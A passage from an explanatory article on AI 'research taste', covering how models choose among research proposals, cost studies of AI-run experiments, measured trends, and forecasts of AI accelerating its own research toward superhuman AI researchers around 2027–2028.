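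| Judge | Proposals to choose from | Average gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (r = 0.8) | 10 | 1.23 |
| Weak (r = 0.4) | 10 | 0.62 |
| Weak (r = 0.4) | 1,000 | 1.30 |
| Strong (r = 0.8) | 100 | 2.01 |
| Weak (r = 0.4) | About 2 million | 2.01 |

The weak judge with 1,000 proposals does slightly better than the strong judge with ten. Shown two random proposals, the strong judge would pick the better one 80% of the time and the weak judge 63%. The weak judge's rate is close to the 64% accuracy implied by Claude Fable 5's score on TASTE. But random pairs include more close calls than TASTE does, so Fable 5 may be a weaker judge than the weak judge here.

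Volume stops being a good substitute for judgement once the expert has more proposals too. If the expert reads 100 proposals, perhaps written by a model, the weak judge would need to read about two million to match the expert. Each tenfold increase in the batch raises the top score by less than the previous increase did.

Real tests help a model with weak judgement much more than extra proposals do. Suppose the model cuts 1,000 proposals to ten and a laboratory tests all ten. The ten will average about 1.07 standard deviations above the mean, and if the experiments reliably identify the best one, it will be about 2.5 above. An expert who started with only ten proposals and tested them all would find a best one only 1.54 above. A model with poor taste can therefore do very well where a laboratory can test its whole shortlist.

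### Costs, copies and traps

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has tried to estimate what such trials cost, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that people had spent about $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed, and two leading contributors said most of their time went on ideas that failed. METR then gave six models up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1% and 1.5% faster, while the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. At METR's rate, people would have gained about 4% for $10,000. That rate is very uncertain, and the models started from a late record, after the easy improvements had been made. But METR had also found elsewhere that agents do better than people on small budgets and fall behind on large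 ones. If volume made up for judgement, larger budgets should have helped agents catch up.

Trials are much cheaper on Jaffe and Sherburn's quickly scored tasks. A run with Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including computing time, and a human attempt cost $9,123. A laboratory could pay for 32 runs for the price of one expert attempt and keep the best.

A model's proposals may also be near copies of one another, like the many metaphors about the river of time. If their quality varies only half as much as that of independent proposals, the weak judge's gain from choosing among 1,000 falls from 1.30 to 0.65, even if it ranks them just as well. A strong judge could gain more than that by choosing among three independent proposals.

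The calculation also assumes that the judge's errors follow a bell curve. But a few bad proposals may look brilliant, for example because they predict a large effect that a specialist would know is impossible. Suppose one proposal in 200 is such a trap, worthless but scored four standard deviations above average. A batch of ten contains a trap about 5% of the time, but a batch of 1,000 almost always does. The trap will usually outscore every ordinary proposal, so the larger batch leads to a worse final choice.

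### How quickly taste is improving

The longest series of measurements comes from Jaffe and Sherburn, who tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. They divided the computing time the best expert needed to reach a given result by the computing time the model needed. Until December 2025, this ratio doubled about every 14 months. Since then it has doubled every three months (95% interval 1.7 to 5 months).

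The fast trend covers less than a year. If it continued for another year, the ratio would grow sixteenfold from Opus 5.5's 2.3, and a model would need about 65 minutes of computing to match an expert's 40 hours. The trend must eventually slow, because even a model with perfect taste has to run at least one experiment.

The models' final scores have not accelerated in the same way. Measured as improvement over a deliberately weak starting solution, they have doubled relative to the expert's about every 14.6 months throughout. Recent models mostly reach a good result sooner, but their final results are not much better. The saved computing time would matter to a company short of chips, but a scientist looking for a discovery cares more about how good the final result is.

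Jaffe and Sherburn also had Claude Fable 5.0 classify 540 of the models' final entries by originality. Neither these nor the experts' entries contained any component that was new to the research literature, so a 40-hour budget may leave little room for invention. Experts changed the structure of an existing technique in 8% of their entries, which models rarely did before GPT-5.6 Sol.

Progress looks slower at predicting how experiments will turn out, another skill that matters for taste. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. The best models' errors are now about halfway between those from assuming that each score will equal the last one and those of a perfect forecaster, who would still make some errors because results vary by chance. If the trend since GPT-4 Turbo continues, models will be 90%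 of the way from that simple assumption to perfect forecasting by October 2030.

Other evidence on trends is more limited. Anthropic's test of next steps compares models released only five months apart, and newer models don't clearly score higher on TASTE.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (*The Tasteful Agent*, 2026) tested models at only one point in time, but their results help explain why a trend on quickly scored tasks may not carry over to other tasks. They collected 502 *decision forks* from agents' work on software and machine learning. At each fork, either two attempts at the same task went in different directions, or one agent tried a direction and later abandoned it for another. A model sees the work up to the fork and chooses between the two directions, and its choice is scored against what happened next. Each pair was shown in both orders. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, chose correctly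 in both orders 59.7% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

The 14 models averaged 62.3% accuracy on forks where a decisive fact was already visible. On forks where the evidence appeared only after further work, they averaged 21%, slightly below guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned longest about these forks, but setting it to reason more didn't change its accuracy. Some of them may have been impossible for anyone to predict. Two human reviewers agreed with nearly all the labels, but they had already seen how each direction turned out.

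Scores on the forks were only partly related to scores on a standard programming benchmark (a correlation of 0.63 across 11 models). The four models with the best programming scores were within four points of each other on that benchmark but almost 11 points apart on the forks. An AI developer could therefore steadily improve its models' programming while making much less progress on their ability to choose directions.

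### How one forecast uses research taste

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, treats research taste as the main influence on how fast AI could improve itself. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the process into three stages. In the first, AI takes over all the coding at a leading company. In the second, faster coding helps less and less because the company has a limited number of chips for experiments, so further progress depends on choosing better experiments. This stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher's taste, which makes it a *superhuman AI researcher*. In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers.

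The model treats taste as the value a researcher gets from each experiment. It has assumed that a top researcher, three standard deviations above the median, gets 3.7 times as much value as the median researcher. Each standard deviation therefore multiplies the value by about 1.55. The main evidence that this multiplier stays constant within the human range is a survey of 12 people. An AI nine standard deviations above the median would get about 50 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher, and nobody knows whether ideas that good exist. The model eventually limits how far taste can rise.

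The forecast also depends on how fast AI climbs this scale as *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grows. The group estimated this rate from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures. Growth in value per experiment depends on both this rate and the spread between researchers, so halving the rate would slow that growth as much as cutting the ratio from 3.7 to 1.9 would.

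But ideas get harder to find as a field advances. If taste improves fast enough to outpace this, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, even without more chips or better coding. The group calls this a *taste-only singularity*. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If each later one takes 20% less time than the last, five doublings take about 20 months, but if each takes 20% more, they take about 45. With the median assumptions in December 2025, each doubling took 20% longer than the last, but in 38% of simulations doublings got faster.

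The forecast is sensitive to how fast AI's taste is assumed to improve. Jaffe and Sherburn put their measurement into the model, using settings from August 2026 by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its developers. In the model, taste then doubled with every 4.6 points on Epoch's index of general capability, instead of about every 8. This raised the chance of a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, because it assumes that skill at choosing problems, which they didn't measure, improves as fast as skill at designing experiments.

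METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) avoids these assumptions by treating taste and software engineering as one skill. The model therefore can't forecast progress after AI surpasses the best researchers. That progress could be much faster if superhuman taste makes experiments far more productive.

### The November 2026 update

In November METR published an investigation inside Anthropic, which estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI's contribution to research explained about 80% of the acceleration.

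Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Under the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of that happening by November had been less than 4%. As recently as August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed. Previously even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Now all the forecasters on the team expect one in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all intellectual work before 2028.

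The forecast dates depend on the method. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, and half of those reached a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. When the simulations also had to match a smaller speed-up in May, that date moved later. A simpler extrapolation of research taste gives July or September 2027, and extrapolating from researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028.

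In the typical simulation that Lifland and colleagues kept, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. They inferred this from the overall speed of progress, without testing any model's taste, and faster coding could explain part of the speed-up. Direct tests gave conflicting results, with the best model ahead of the experts on Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks but well behind researchers on TASTE.

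METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, where someone has already decided what counts as success. People who think the gap will last where feedback is scarce would expect AI to improve fastest on these tasks. A doubling on such tasks is weak evidence that models are getting better at choosing research questions, although faster progress in general might help with that too.

Outsiders can check only part of the case that AI progress is accelerating. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that results from unreleased models rule this out. Anthropic also had METR redact its analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow research down. Mowshowitz wasn't surprised by the acceleration, but in *Quickly, There’s No Time* he puts the chance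 of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%.

### Slower forecasts

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded the automation company Mechanize, expected a much longer wait. On Patel's podcast in April 2025, before any of the 2026 results, they predicted that artificial general intelligence would take another three decades. They argued that even reasoning models lacked some of the intelligence that animals have, and that research needs computing power as well as researchers. If chips are the main limit, a million automated researchers would mostly be waiting to run experiments. Better taste would get more out of each experiment, so the disagreement with the AI Futures Project is partly about how large that gain could be.

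The writer Ramez Naam doubts that benchmarks reflect what AI can do inside a company. METR's best-known chart tracks the length of tasks AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a human. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares task lengths extrapolated from such benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's own records. He finds that AI can handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with an 80% success rate. The benchmarks imply roughly nine hours and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's figure rose much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on benchmarks predicted.

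He thinks much of the difference is because benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to check, as Wei also noted, while ordinary work is messier. But some of the gap comes from how people measured task lengths. METR timed generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knew the code might finish up to ten times faster. Even after a tenfold correction, gaps of about three and four times would remain. The 80% standard also makes the agents look weaker than a lower one would, since OpenAI estimated that they completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours.

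Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a smaller estimate of this gap. It estimates that AI can handle tasks two or three times as long on METR's benchmark as on randomly chosen work inside AI companies, and that the difference isn't growing rapidly. But on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, it finds that the length AI can handle half the time is about 20 times that on METR's benchmark. Extrapolating from those tasks to research in general would greatly overestimate what AI can do, even if both lengths were growing at the same rate.

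Naam also doubts that AI's help with research is strong enough to keep accelerating progress by itself, and in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* he estimates that the effect would have to be five to ten times stronger. Tom Cunningham and colleagues found a smaller shortfall in an economic model that Jaffe and Sherburn describe. AI would have to raise research effort by about 15% for each point on Epoch's index, and the estimated rise was about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues left out research taste. When Jaffe and Sherburn added it at the rate they had measured, progress sustained itself under most of the plausible assumptions, provided that AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people. If a third of the money went to human researchers, perhaps because a company wanted them to choose the problems, progress sustained itself only under the more favourable half of those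 assumptions.
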